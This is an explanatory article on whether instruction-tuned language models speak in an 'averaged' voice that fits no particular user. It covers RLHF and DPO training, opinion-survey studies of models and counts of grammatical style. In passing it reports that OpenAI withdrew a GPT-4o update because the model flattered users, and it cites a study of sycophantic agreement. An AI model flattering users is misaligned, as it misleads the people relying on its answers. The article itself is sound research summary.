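# The generic "averaged" voice of instruction-tuned language models and why it can fit no particular user

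## What the claim says, and four meanings of "average"

An instruction-tuned language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a text-generating program trained to answer requests. Many people use the same model, and they often don't describe themselves or say how they want it to reply. The opinions, style and content of its replies in that case are its default voice, which critics call averaged. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that current training optimises for a hypothetical "average user" who "represents no real person particularly well".

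Suppose three people ask a chatbot, in the same words, for a condolence note to a colleague whose father has died. Anna hardly knows the colleague and wants two plain sentences. Tomasz goes to the same church and wants a prayer. Mei worked under the father for years and wants a funny story about him. Each receives much the same paragraph, with an expression of sorrow, a hope that good memories will bring comfort, and an offer of help. None of them would call it bad, but it isn't what any of them wanted.

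Some of this misfit would occur however the model was trained. Given identical text, a model draws its replies from the same distribution no matter who is typing, so no model could have told the three apart. Training does determine which replies are likely, how much they vary, and how much the distribution changes when Tomasz adds that he would like a prayer.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

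Developers first train a base model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of writing by people with all sorts of aims and skills. This model only continues text. All later training is called post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, compares models from before and after it. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with the right name, then runs on into state governors, an executive order and scraps of calendar text. Tülu 3 405B, which has had post-training, gives the name and the dates of the two terms, then stops.

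Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect example requests with good replies and train the model to reproduce the replies. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write such replies, producing a set that covered about 13,000 prompts (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Other models now write some of the replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a set of "ideal responses written by humans or existing models".

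The next stage, preference tuning, uses comparisons between replies. Ouyang and colleagues asked a contractor to rank between four and nine replies to one prompt. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. Developers use such pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, higher for replies that raters would probably like. The assistant then writes replies to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty limits how far the assistant moves from the model it started as. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

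The optimisation pressure, written β, is how hard the training pushes towards high reward against that penalty. The later sections follow the notation of *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026), where a larger β means more pressure. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses β for the strength of the penalty, so a larger β there means less pressure. Its method, DPO, uses no separate reward model. It takes the same pairs and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. DPO and the method with a reward model have the same mathematical objective, and both start from pooled comparisons.

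### Where many judgements become one signal

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists aggregation as a separate step, in which developers combine several raters' verdicts on the same reply, for instance by majority. Often, though, there is only one verdict. Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor label most comparisons to save money. Developers then pool the raters' judgments later and less visibly, when they fit the reward model. The formula for fitting it uses a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected reply, but has no term for the rater. If someone with Anna's taste judged one pair and someone with Tomasz's taste judged the next, the model still gives each reply a single score, and fitting finds the scores that minimize the total error across all pairs. DPO uses the same three inputs. Instruction tuning also pools people's tastes, since it trains one model on replies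 by many writers, with only the reply as the target.

Comparison data loses more than the rater's identity. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that a comparison does not record why a rater preferred a reply, how strongly, or what they wanted that neither reply offered. Tomasz, shown two secular notes, picks the better one, and the data does not record that he wanted a prayer. Lambert similarly notes that the preferred reply is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong.

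Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to infer what the author of each prompt had wanted, rather than to vote as members of the public for what they themselves enjoyed. The researchers wrote the instructions for judging and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. Most of the contractors were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters might have, and what pooling their judgements means depends on the role. If raters extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, their disagreements are errors in copying that judgement, and the resulting voice is closer to a company's house style than to a public average. If they supply evidence of what a community thinks, the share on each side matters, and a majority label discards it. If they hold a kind of authority, as a representative panel whose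 vote settles the matter, a default that suits the majority could be fair even to people it does not suit.

Some training pipelines use no human comparisons. For Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) paired preferred replies from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, with rejected ones from a much weaker model, Qwen3 0.6B. They reasoned that a model learns from a consistent gap in quality between the two. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) counts 125,000 such pairs in the Olmo 3 data it analyses, along with others for which GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected replies from those of 23 open models. In the reinforcement-learning stage that follows, Ettinger and colleagues used programs to check answers in mathematics and code, and a language model to score open-ended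 chat. Human taste reaches such a model indirectly, through whatever shaped the models that wrote and judged the replies. It is hard to say how common this is among commercial models because, according to Lambert, the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown. "An average of people" may therefore be a poor account of where a current model's voice comes from, even if that voice is bland.

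### Four things the word can mean

People who call the default voice averaged may have any of four things in mind. The condolence note can illustrate all of them.

| Meaning of "average" | Example |
|---|---|
| The mean of human answers or styles | Half the raters like notes of 40 words and half like 200, and the model writes 120. |
| The modal answer, meaning the single most common one | Sixty raters in a hundred would leave religion out, and every note leaves it out. |
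| The compromise that wins most comparisons across raters | The all-purpose paragraph is the second choice of Anna, Tomasz and Mei alike. |
| A fixed style outside the human range | Every note contains the same stock phrase, far more often than any group of people writes it. |

How badly a mean fits depends on how tastes are spread. If most people want something near 120 words, the mean suits most people. It suits nobody only when tastes form clusters with a gap between them, as Gârbacea depicts them.

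A modal answer, by contrast, fits the majority exactly. Sixty users in a hundred get the secular note they wanted, leaving forty who wanted something else. But the share of users an answer fits exactly shrinks quickly when it has to be right in several respects. If 60 per cent of users share the majority preference on each of five features (length, warmth, formality and so on) and the features are independent, only about 8 per cent share it on all five. Real tastes are surely correlated, so the true share would be different, but a voice made up entirely of popular choices could still suit few people completely.

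The claim that the averaged voice "fits no one" is strongest when "average" means a compromise. Suppose the raters divide into equal thirds with the tastes of Anna, Tomasz and Mei, and each third ranks its own kind of note first and the all-purpose paragraph second. Two thirds of the raters then prefer the paragraph to any one of the special notes. The paragraph wins an average of 67 per cent of its comparisons, and the special notes win 44 per cent. A Borda count, which is a voting rule that ranks options by this average, would therefore choose the paragraph even though it is nobody's first choice.

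No weighting of the raters would explain a style outside the human range. Such a style may come from the reward model, which only approximates what people like. If it scores a surface feature such as length too highly, training can push that feature well past what any rater would have wanted.

Gârbacea's essay moves between the first three meanings. A reward model in the empty space between clusters is a mean. Her example in which 60 per cent of raters prefer directness, 40 per cent prefer caveats, and the model becomes direct is a mode. The "middle position that may satisfy neither" is a compromise. These are different predictions, so evidence for one can be evidence against another. The same data can lead to different outcomes depending on optimisation pressure. Dierking and colleagues note that strong pressure can turn the small reward gap left by a slight majority into a near-certain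 preference, while weaker pressure would leave both answers possible.

### Three questions about a model

Representativeness, output diversity and steerability are separate properties of a model. Representativeness is how closely its default spread of answers matches the spread in a human population. Output diversity is how much its replies to the same prompt differ from one another. Steerability is how well it adopts a view or style that the prompt describes or demonstrates. The terms "representativeness" and "steerability" follow *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which put survey questions to models with and without a description of the person to imitate.

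A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that recommends a recipe with animal products by default and should switch when it learns that the user is vegan. If its default is always the same beef stew, it has no output diversity and represents no vegans, yet it may be perfectly steerable. A model can also be representative but not steerable. If 60 per cent of people in a country answer yes to a survey question, a model that answers yes in 60 per cent of runs is fully representative on that question, but if it still does so after a user has asked it to argue for no, it is useless to that user. And a model can be diverse without being representative, for example if it writes ten condolence notes with different lengths and images, all built around a prayer, for a town where hardly anyone prays.

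A high score is not always desirable either. Rafailov and colleagues observe that if half of all people believe a misconception, nobody wants a model to assert it half the time. Representativeness is a sensible aim for questions of taste and value, but not for questions of fact.

### What would support the claim, and what would refute it

"It can fit no particular user" is a claim about what a model is able to do, so evidence about default replies alone cannot establish it. Supporting it would require showing that people who state their wishes, or supply samples of their own writing, still get replies that suit them no better than the default. The claim would fail if such people, judging blind, reliably preferred replies adapted to them, or if a sizeable group wanted exactly the default.

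A weaker reading is that the default fits few people well, although the model can be adapted. Evidence for this would be that people's first choices vary widely and seldom include the default. It would be evidence against this reading if a large group preferred the default to good and varied alternatives. The alternatives have to be good because, if nearly every rater prefers a tuned model to an untuned one, that shows only that the tuned model's replies are better than poor ones. Anna, Tomasz and Mei could all prefer the all-purpose paragraph in such a comparison.

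Developers have more or less accepted the weaker reading. OpenAI withdrew a GPT‑4o update because it flattered users. Its April 2025 notice about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that "a single default can't capture every preference" and pointed to custom instructions and a planned choice of personalities. Ouyang and colleagues had already suggested models that groups could prompt or fine-tune to represent them. Gârbacea also ends up accepting the weaker reading, since her remedy, personalisation, presupposes that a model can learn to suit one person. She doubts that prompts alone will do this, because she thinks they guide surface behaviour and leave deeper patterns of reasoning much as they were.

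That doubt leaves room for an intermediate result, in which a model follows a request for two sentences or a prayer but still writes in its usual voice. Another reason tests of adaptation need a control is that a note written for one user may also be better for others. If Tomasz prefers the note written for him to the default, testers should show both to Anna. If she prefers the same note by as much, the model has written a better note without yet fitting it to Tomasz.

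## Opinion surveys given to language models

Opinion polls are a convenient way to find out whom a model's default answers resemble, because pollsters have already recorded people's answers along with their age, income, party and religion. A researcher only has to ask a model the same questions. Santurkar and colleagues did this in 2023 with a dataset they named OpinionQA, and much of the later work either reuses their questions or disputes their method.

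### The OpinionQA study

OpinionQA contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran in the United States between 2017 and 2021, on subjects from gun ownership to driverless cars. Each poll had about 2,500 to 10,000 respondents. Santurkar and colleagues sorted the respondents into 60 overlapping groups, such as Southerners, widowed people, Mormons and people with a family income of $100,000 or more. They tested four base models and five models with some instruction or preference tuning, all from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. All nine models are now obsolete, but researchers still use the questions and the score.

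Given a question with options labelled A to D, a model assigns each letter a probability of coming next. The researchers used these probabilities instead of written answers. They rescaled them to add up to one and treated them as the answers of a population, so a probability of 0.2 on A counted as 20 per cent of people choosing A. They left refusals out and compared them separately.

Most survey options run in order, say from "a great deal" to "not at all", and a model that is one step off should lose less than a model at the wrong end. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance, WD. This is the smallest amount of moving that turns one distribution into the other, where shifting all the probability by one option costs 1. With N options the distance can't exceed N − 1, so the score for a question is

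score = 1 − WD / (N − 1)

and a model's representativeness is the average over all questions. It is 1 if the model and the people match exactly, and 0 if they sit at opposite ends of every scale.

By this measure, each of the 60 groups was closer to the whole population than any model was. Most models agreed with the population about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. OpenAI's tuned models scored lower than its base models and matched different groups best. The scores for six groups show both changes.

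| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate education | 0.775 | 0.716 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The base models came closest to people with low incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's tuned models came closest to people who were liberal, well educated, wealthier and, for the most part, not religious. It is easy to read this as a move towards liberals. But the tuned model in the table is further than the base model from every group, including liberals and postgraduates. It simply lost less ground with them. (text-davinci-003 is not just davinci after tuning, so some of the difference may have other causes.)

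The new ranking may partly reflect who rated the replies. InstructGPT's contractors were predominantly young, Southeast Asian or white, and college-educated, and almost none were 65 or over. Every model poorly matched the opinions of people 65 and over, widowed people, and those who often attend religious services. Santurkar and colleagues note the resemblance but do not claim to have recovered the raters' opinions, because OpenAI has not published who rated replies for its commercial models.

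They also tested steerability, meaning whether a model can be prompted to answer like a particular group, on 22 groups and 500 questions that often divide those groups. They identified the group to the model with an answer to an earlier survey question, a short self-description, or an instruction to pretend to be a member. For each question they kept whichever method worked best, which favors the models. Every model except ada, the smallest, moved somewhat closer to the target groups, but the gains were modest. In most cases all groups gained by a similar factor, so the model still matched some of them better than others.

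A last measure, consistency, is the share of topics on which a model best matches the same group as it does overall. Scores ranged from 0.388 to 0.622. Even text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which were liberal on most subjects, were closest to conservatives on religion. The default voice of these models was therefore hard to assign to any one kind of person, and Santurkar and colleagues call it a patchwork. They add that people also hold seemingly inconsistent views.

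### What a high score means

Suppose 20 per cent of people pick the first of four ordered options on a survey question, 40 per cent the second, 30 per cent the third and 10 per cent the fourth. A model that always picks the second, the most common answer, is one step away from people who chose the first or third and two steps away from those who chose the fourth. The distance is 0.2 + 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.7, and the score is 1 − 0.7/3, or about 0.77, which is the highest score any fixed answer can get.

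A model that answers at random puts 25 per cent on each option. The running totals are 20, 60 and 90 per cent for the people and 25, 50 and 75 per cent for the model, so the gaps are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. The distance is the sum of these gaps, 0.30, which gives a score of 0.90. This is higher than the score of a model that always gives the most popular answer.

Comparing a model's distribution of answers with a group's makes sense if the model is supposed to stand in for a population, because people in a population disagree. But it means that a model can score well by spreading its probability across the options. A model that answers at random scores a perfect 1 with a group that splits evenly over four options, but only 0.63 with a group that splits 70, 20, 10 and 0 percent. A reader might conclude that the model represents the first group better, but its score is higher only because that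 group is more evenly divided.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, argue that this is largely what happened. They asked 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. All the models were biased towards the option labelled "A", and the smaller ones chose it almost regardless of the question. Reversing the two answers to the question about sex could make GPT-2 seem to represent a population with far too many women or far too few.

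To remove this bias, the researchers averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options. The base models' answers were then split almost evenly among the options on every question, including whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most people say no. The tuned models' answers depended more on the question but were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4, the model most similar to the human populations, was closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

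Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern outside the census, in the OpinionQA polls and in international surveys covering 60 national populations. This matters because a model has no sex or health insurance, so an even split may be as good an answer as any to census questions. Among the OpinionQA groups for income, ideology and religion, the answers closest to an even split came from the low-income, moderate, Protestant and Catholic groups, which base models had seemed to represent. Among the groups for age and marital status, people aged 65 and over and the widowed were furthest from an even split. This is a strong argument against reading anything into the ranking of groups for base models. It also makes a base model's high representativeness weak evidence that the model captured public opinion before tuning made it less representative.

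If liberal, educated raters had shaped the tuned models' opinions, reward models should score the answers of liberal graduates highly. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven openly available reward models on 493 OpinionQA questions, turning each model's scores for the options into a distribution. The models best matched people from the South with less formal education. People earning under $30,000 and people who named neither main party nor "independent" also ranked high. The rankings were similar across the seven models, with an average correlation of 0.67. But these are nearly the same groups that ada, a base model, matched best in 2023, so an even spread of scores could explain this match as well. None of the seven is the reward model OpenAI used, and the raters' influence on text-davinci-003 remains an open question.

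### A modal answer rather than a mean

When Santurkar and colleagues tested text-davinci-003, it typically put more than 0.99 of its probability on a single option, so near-uniform answers cannot explain its low score. The score is low because, as the arithmetic above shows, a model that always gives one answer loses points on any question that divides people, even if it gives the most popular answer.

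A model that settles on one answer to a survey question could settle on the most common answer or the average one. Suppose 45 per cent of people strongly approve of a president, 35 per cent strongly disapprove and the rest are in between. A model that gave the most common answer would always strongly approve, while one that averaged people's positions would give lukewarm replies. A model that reproduced the whole distribution would strongly approve in 45 per cent of runs and strongly disapprove in 35 per cent.

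text-davinci-003 did neither. Asked about Joe Biden, it put over 99 per cent on approval. To check whether this was typical, Santurkar and colleagues made a second version of each political group's answers, sharpened until almost all the weight was on the group's most common answer. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003's answers converged on the sharpened answers of liberals and moderates. Its opinions were thus the modal opinions of some groups, held with a uniformity that those groups do not have. This is the second of the four meanings of "average", with the qualification that the majority in question is a majority of liberals and moderates, not necessarily of the country. Such a voice suits a Democrat who disapproves of Biden no better than it suits a Republican.

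The bias towards "A" could explain this result, because a model that always chose the same letter would also put 0.99 on one option. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the options in other orders and report that the results held. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the reported shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups could come from order and label effects. Later experiments find the collapse onto one answer even without lettered options, so it has more support than the shift towards these groups.

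The collapse also affects how to interpret the steering results. If a model told to answer as a Republican gave the most common Republican answer every time, it could not score above 0.77 on the made-up question, although many Republican users would be content with its answer. The steering score measures whether the model reproduces disagreements within a group, which a user who wants help from a model that shares their view doesn't need. Modest gains in the score therefore don't establish that the models were poor at adopting one stated view.

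### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A model that always gives the majority's answer may still contain information about the minority. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this first with artificial targets. They instructed GPT-4o to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent of the time, and called it 200 times. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time, so it was using the percentages to choose a single answer. When the target gave the numbers 1 to 5 equal chances, the model chose one number in 94.3 per cent of calls. On each of five other targets, it gave the same answer in at least 98 per cent of calls.

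Raising the temperature setting, which makes a model's choices more random, does not solve the problem. The researchers calculated that recovering the 70/30 split would in some cases require a temperature of about 17, but the interface allows at most 2. Newer models share at least part of the defect. When Jang and colleagues asked five other tuned models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for a random number between 1 and 100, each tended to give one particular number.

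GPT-4o was almost exactly right when it had to state the target distribution in a single reply, as a list of probabilities, but in these artificial cases the prompt had already given the percentages. A more informative test used real opinions, from 100 OpinionQA questions with five-point scales. The researchers had GPT-4o answer as 100 different personas, each with a race, sex, age, education, income and party, and pooled the answers. They measured the error by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. The pooled answers had an error of 0.46. When GPT-4o instead estimated how the public would answer, without personas, the error was 0.22.

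The personas failed mainly because their answers varied too little. The researchers ran a subset of 100 persona–question pairs 50 times each, and 57 gave the same answer every time. A persona with six traits describes many thousands of people who disagree with one another, so its answers should vary more than those of one person asked the same question 50 times. Drawing the personas from the people who had actually answered each poll did not help (the error was 0.48). Varying the order of the options, the wording of the question and the place of the persona in the prompt reduced the error to 0.36.

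In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion using free-text answers instead of multiple choice. They put 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew poll to the base and tuned versions of three open models: Qwen3 14B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B. The models answered as if in an interview, once for the general public and once for each of six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants. Another model then sorted the answers into Pew's four categories. When the results were converted to the OpinionQA score, the base models averaged about 0.85 to 0.86 and the tuned models 0.77 to 0.81. An even split would have scored 0.81.

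The tuned versions of two fairly recent model families were no better than random answers, or were worse, at reproducing a spread of opinion. The base models beat the even split in 20 of 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance, which is some evidence that they do more than spread their answers out. By total variation, which gives no credit for near misses, they beat it in only 11 of 21. This much weaker result suggests that base models put their answers in roughly the right region of the scale without getting the proportions right.

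Base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70 per cent of their real size, while tuned models roughly doubled them. So a tuned model answering as a Republican tends to give the answer of a stereotyped Republican. This fits the 2023 finding that text-davinci-003 gave the most common answers but reflected little of the disagreement among respondents.

The tuned model in each pair was usually the better estimator. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on estimation, did best, with a total variation error of 0.14 compared with 0.27 for an even split. Grief-Albert and colleagues could not compare it with its base version because companies do not release the base versions of their leading models. It is unknown whether base models at that scale would still be better at producing varied answers.

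Tuned models may lack reliable knowledge of what people think, rather than merely failing to show it. They may have read some of Pew's published results in training, but on questions that nobody has polled, there may be nothing reliable behind their estimates. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models to state how likely travellers of various ages and education levels were to choose each of 300 American airports as a destination. When asked repeatedly, each model soon settled on its own consistent set of favourites. Different models disagreed, even within one family, so they cannot all be right about travellers. Llama models of different sizes named the same top five destinations in fewer than 13 per cent of cases, and the differences between them were larger than those that any change of prompt produced within a single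 model.

Post-training leaves much of a model's information about disagreement in place, even though the tuned model answers in an averaged voice. The model may give a fair estimate of how opinion divides on a tax, but it gives the same answer each time a user asks for a single opinion on it. Jang and colleagues found this lack of variation in base models too, but it was worse in the tuned version in all three model families they compared.

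### Newer surveys and other countries

OpinionQA is based on American surveys, and Santurkar and colleagues warned against extending its results to other societies. Later studies elsewhere have produced less consistent results, partly because researchers use different surveys and different ways of getting answers from models.

*A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) had Chinese and American models simulate respondents from both countries. It found that the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, on American opinion about abortion came mainly from simulating Democrats and liberals. The model did badly on Chinese opinion about capitalism, mostly because it misjudged people without a college degree and people with low incomes, who made up 43.9 per cent of the Chinese respondents. The experiment tests imitation rather than default answers, but it suggests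 that the advantage of liberal Americans is not limited to models from American developers, and that poorer and less educated people can be hard for a model to imitate in China as well.

Researchers have also given models the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family, politics and trust. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as survey respondents, cites work in which models' answers varied little and had a bias that changed from topic to topic. Both patterns resemble those seen in text-davinci-003. *GYROval* (2026), which presents a test of models' cultural values, describes a study in which Shen and colleagues gave ten models the same survey. The answers were volatile and depended on the position of the options, whichever scoring method the researchers used.

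Newer models may be more internally consistent than early ones. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) tested whether models took the same side on related questions. All the models did so on gender fairness. On atheism and democracy, GPT-3.5-Turbo was only 50 per cent consistent, while the others were fully consistent. The consistency score in OpinionQA instead measured whether a model resembled the same groups across topics. A model can always take the same side on democracy and still resemble conservatives on religion and liberals on guns.

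### Do ticked boxes predict written replies?

People usually ask a chatbot to do things like draft a letter to the council or explain a dispute, rather than answer multiple-choice survey questions, and the response may or may not express an opinion. Santurkar and colleagues left open whether their results would apply to such requests.

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on a left–right scale and a libertarian–authoritarian scale. Most earlier studies had forced models to pick one of the test's options. The models gave substantively different answers when they were free not to choose, and their answers changed again in a more realistic open-ended setting. Paraphrasing a question could also change the answer.

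Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave three small tuned models 158 OpinionQA questions about gender, each as multiple choice, as a set of statements to rate for agreement, and as an open question. Mistral 7B's answers were the closest to the public's in the multiple-choice and open formats and the furthest away on the rating scales. Gemma 3 12B showed the reverse. The researchers attribute part of this reversal to their averaging of the ratings for each option, which by itself brings a distribution closer to the human one.

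Multiple-choice and free-text results agreed more closely than the headline suggests. With the options treated as unordered categories, two of the three models' answers were about as far from the public's in one format as in the other. On a separate set of questions about gender stereotypes, however, Mistral 7B went from the most biased of the three in multiple choice to the least biased in free text. All three models took no position more often when they could write freely, so a forced choice can produce an opinion that a user might never have seen.

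Merzlyakova and colleagues also point out that only about 40 per cent of the OpinionQA questions have clearly ordered options. For the rest, the Wasserstein distance relies on steps between options that may not exist. For example, the options of men being better, women being better and no difference do not form a scale as "a lot", "some" and "not much" do. For questions whose last option is neutral, Santurkar and colleagues placed that option at the midpoint. This problem does not overturn the main results, but small differences between group scores deserve little weight.

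Forced choice may not exaggerate a model's leanings. *GYROval* reports that some studies find stronger cultural leanings when researchers remove the fixed options. A later study of political topics by Röttger and colleagues, summarised in *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), found that models from different companies leaned consistently in the same direction. The survey format makes individual measurements unreliable, but it does not seem to be the only cause of a shared political leaning.

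A free-text reply can also include several opinions, which a survey cannot record. A model asked about gun control may set out three positions and endorse none. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that much of the apparent loss of variety after tuning occurs because tuned models drop irrelevant and unhelpful material and write longer replies, each covering what several base-model replies would have said. A multiple-choice test allows only one answer, so it makes the model's range of opinions look narrower than it is.

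Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked a representative sample of 1,208 Americans about 60 questions, grouped their opinions into clusters, and had people rate whether the replies of eight models represented their view. They scored each reply by the share of clusters it represented. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, so a typical reply left more than half of the clusters unrepresented. By this measure, putting several views into one reply restores some of the lost variety, but not most of it.

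Surveys are good evidence of which positions a model takes when it has to take one, and of how much those positions vary from run to run, but they don't measure most of what people notice in a voice. Two people might give the same answer to every question in a Pew poll and still want different condolence notes, since pollsters don't ask how long such a note should be or whether it should contain a prayer.

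These surveys also reveal little about how well a model fits one person, since a model can match a group's spread of answers and still contradict many of its members. A survey can test individual fit only if researchers score the model against one person's own answers. *Probable but Not Valid* describes such an experiment, in which researchers built a simulated respondent for each of 1,052 Americans and scored its answers against how consistently that person answered the same questions twice. In another study the audit cites, a model predicted people's missing answers well but did less well on questions the survey had never asked.

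## Measurements of grammar and style

Linguists have counted features of style for decades, and their counts provide a fairly direct test of whether a model's default voice is an average of human writing. If it is, the model should use each grammatical feature about as often as people do on average in the same kind of text. The model might instead use only a small part of the range of human writing, or write in a way that hardly anyone does.

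### Counting features

In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber published a list of 67 features of English that a program can count, including past-tense verbs, contractions, passives and hedges such as "almost". The counts describe a text's style much more than its subject. Many features rise and fall together. Stories, for instance, have many past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, while legal contracts have few of either. Biber used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding such groups, to reduce the features to six dimensions. One runs from "involved" language, such as a chat between friends, to "informational" language with many nouns. Another measures how narrative a text is.

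A register is the variety of language that suits a situation, such as a research article or a casual conversation. Registers differ so much that an average over all of them would describe no sensible text, so a fair comparison needs human writing of the same kind. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) therefore had models continue human texts. They collected 12,000 English texts, including academic articles, news, fiction, podcasts, blogs and film scripts, and took two consecutive chunks of about 500 words from each. Each model received the first chunk and wrote the next 500 words, which the researchers compared with the second human chunk. They told the tuned models to keep the same style, tone and diction, and gave the base models only the text. They then dropped every text on which at least one model had refused or failed, which left 8,290.

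The researchers counted 66 of Biber's features in the output of GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Llama 3. The table gives an invented example of each of five features, along with GPT-4o's rate as a multiple of the human rate.

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "*Smiling at each visitor*, he opened the door." | 5.3 |
| "That" clause as subject | "*That he knew my name* surprised me." | 2.6 |
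| Nominalisation (a noun made from a verb or adjective) | "His *encouragement* led to my *improvement*." | 2.1 |
| Phrasal coordination | "We will miss his *warmth and wisdom*." | 1.9 |
| Agentless passive | "The flowers *were delivered* on Monday." | about 0.5 |

The tuned models used present participial clauses at 2 to 5 times the human rate and nominalisations at 1.5 to 2 times. The base versions of Llama 3 were much closer to the human rates, so their training text can't be the main cause of the difference. The 70-billion-parameter Llama models were no closer to human style than the 8-billion ones.

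These rates are hard to explain as an average, because the models were given a sample of the style they were supposed to match and still exceeded the human average several times over. The rates don't by themselves put the style outside the human range, since some people also use many participles. The combination of features is stronger evidence. Reinhart and colleagues trained a classifier to identify, from the feature counts alone, whether a person or which of the six models wrote a text. It was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for guessing. Most of its mistakes confused two sizes of the same model, and it classified only 4.2 per cent of the models' texts as human.

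Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, ran a similar test on 16 models with a corpus of British English and scored the texts on Biber's six dimensions. They also measured how much the style of each human text changed between its first and second parts, since human style varies too. Most models shifted towards more informational language and more explicit reference, spelling out things that people leave to context. They differed little from the human texts in narrative style. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B did best, with an average shift about as large as the one between two parts of a human text.

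Temperature had no systematic effect on these scores, but the instructions did. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long set of instructions that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT, its style shifted so much that it was closer to GPT-4's than to its own style under a short instruction. Some of what users take for a model's voice may therefore come from the product's hidden instructions. Different models also shifted by different amounts, and *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), a companion paper by the same researchers, concludes that there is no single "AI language". The shifts were much larger in Czech, where the best model scored about as badly as the worst models did in English.

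### How far the voice changes with genre

In *Interpretable Stylistic Variation in Human and LLM Writing*, Rallapalli, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found that models adapt their style to the genre. They analysed 467,985 texts in eight genres, written by people and by 11 models from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models were given only a title and the name of the genre, with no sample to continue and no request to sound human. When the researchers averaged Biber's features for each pairing of a genre with a source, the averages grouped by genre more than by source, so a model's recipes were more like human recipes than like its own news stories.

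This is good evidence against one uniform voice, but it is compatible with what Reinhart and colleagues found. Human-written recipes and research abstracts also differ enormously, so a model can follow the genre and still put too many nominalisations in both. Rallapalli and colleagues found a similar noun-heavy tendency, which was strongest in the chat-tuned models, and those models tended to cluster together. Variation between genres doesn't help a user who finds the model's condolence notes stiff.

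Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, tested whether a few examples would fix the problem. They described a situation to seven tuned open models, such as two people talking about a given topic, and asked for a text that suited it. They covered conversation, academic writing, how-to articles, stories and news. Then they compared 600 model texts with 600 human ones in each register, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

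MMD² = (average similarity between human texts) + (average similarity between model texts) − 2 × (average similarity between a human text and a model text)

The result is near zero only if the two sets of texts are spread out in the same way. A model that wrote a perfectly average text every time would do badly, because its texts would be too similar to one another.

Two samples of human texts rarely differed by more than about 0.0025. Every model was further than that from the human texts in every register. Conversation was especially hard, with all seven models less involved than real speakers. Adding one, two or three human examples to the prompt usually made a small difference. Llama 3.1 8B improved a great deal on stories and news, but no model reached the human range. This is a strict test, since three texts can't show a model how 600 people vary. As with the opinion surveys, a single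 user also doesn't need a human-like spread. But the result does show that a handful of examples doesn't turn a tuned model into a typical writer in the register. A later section covers whether samples from one named author work better.

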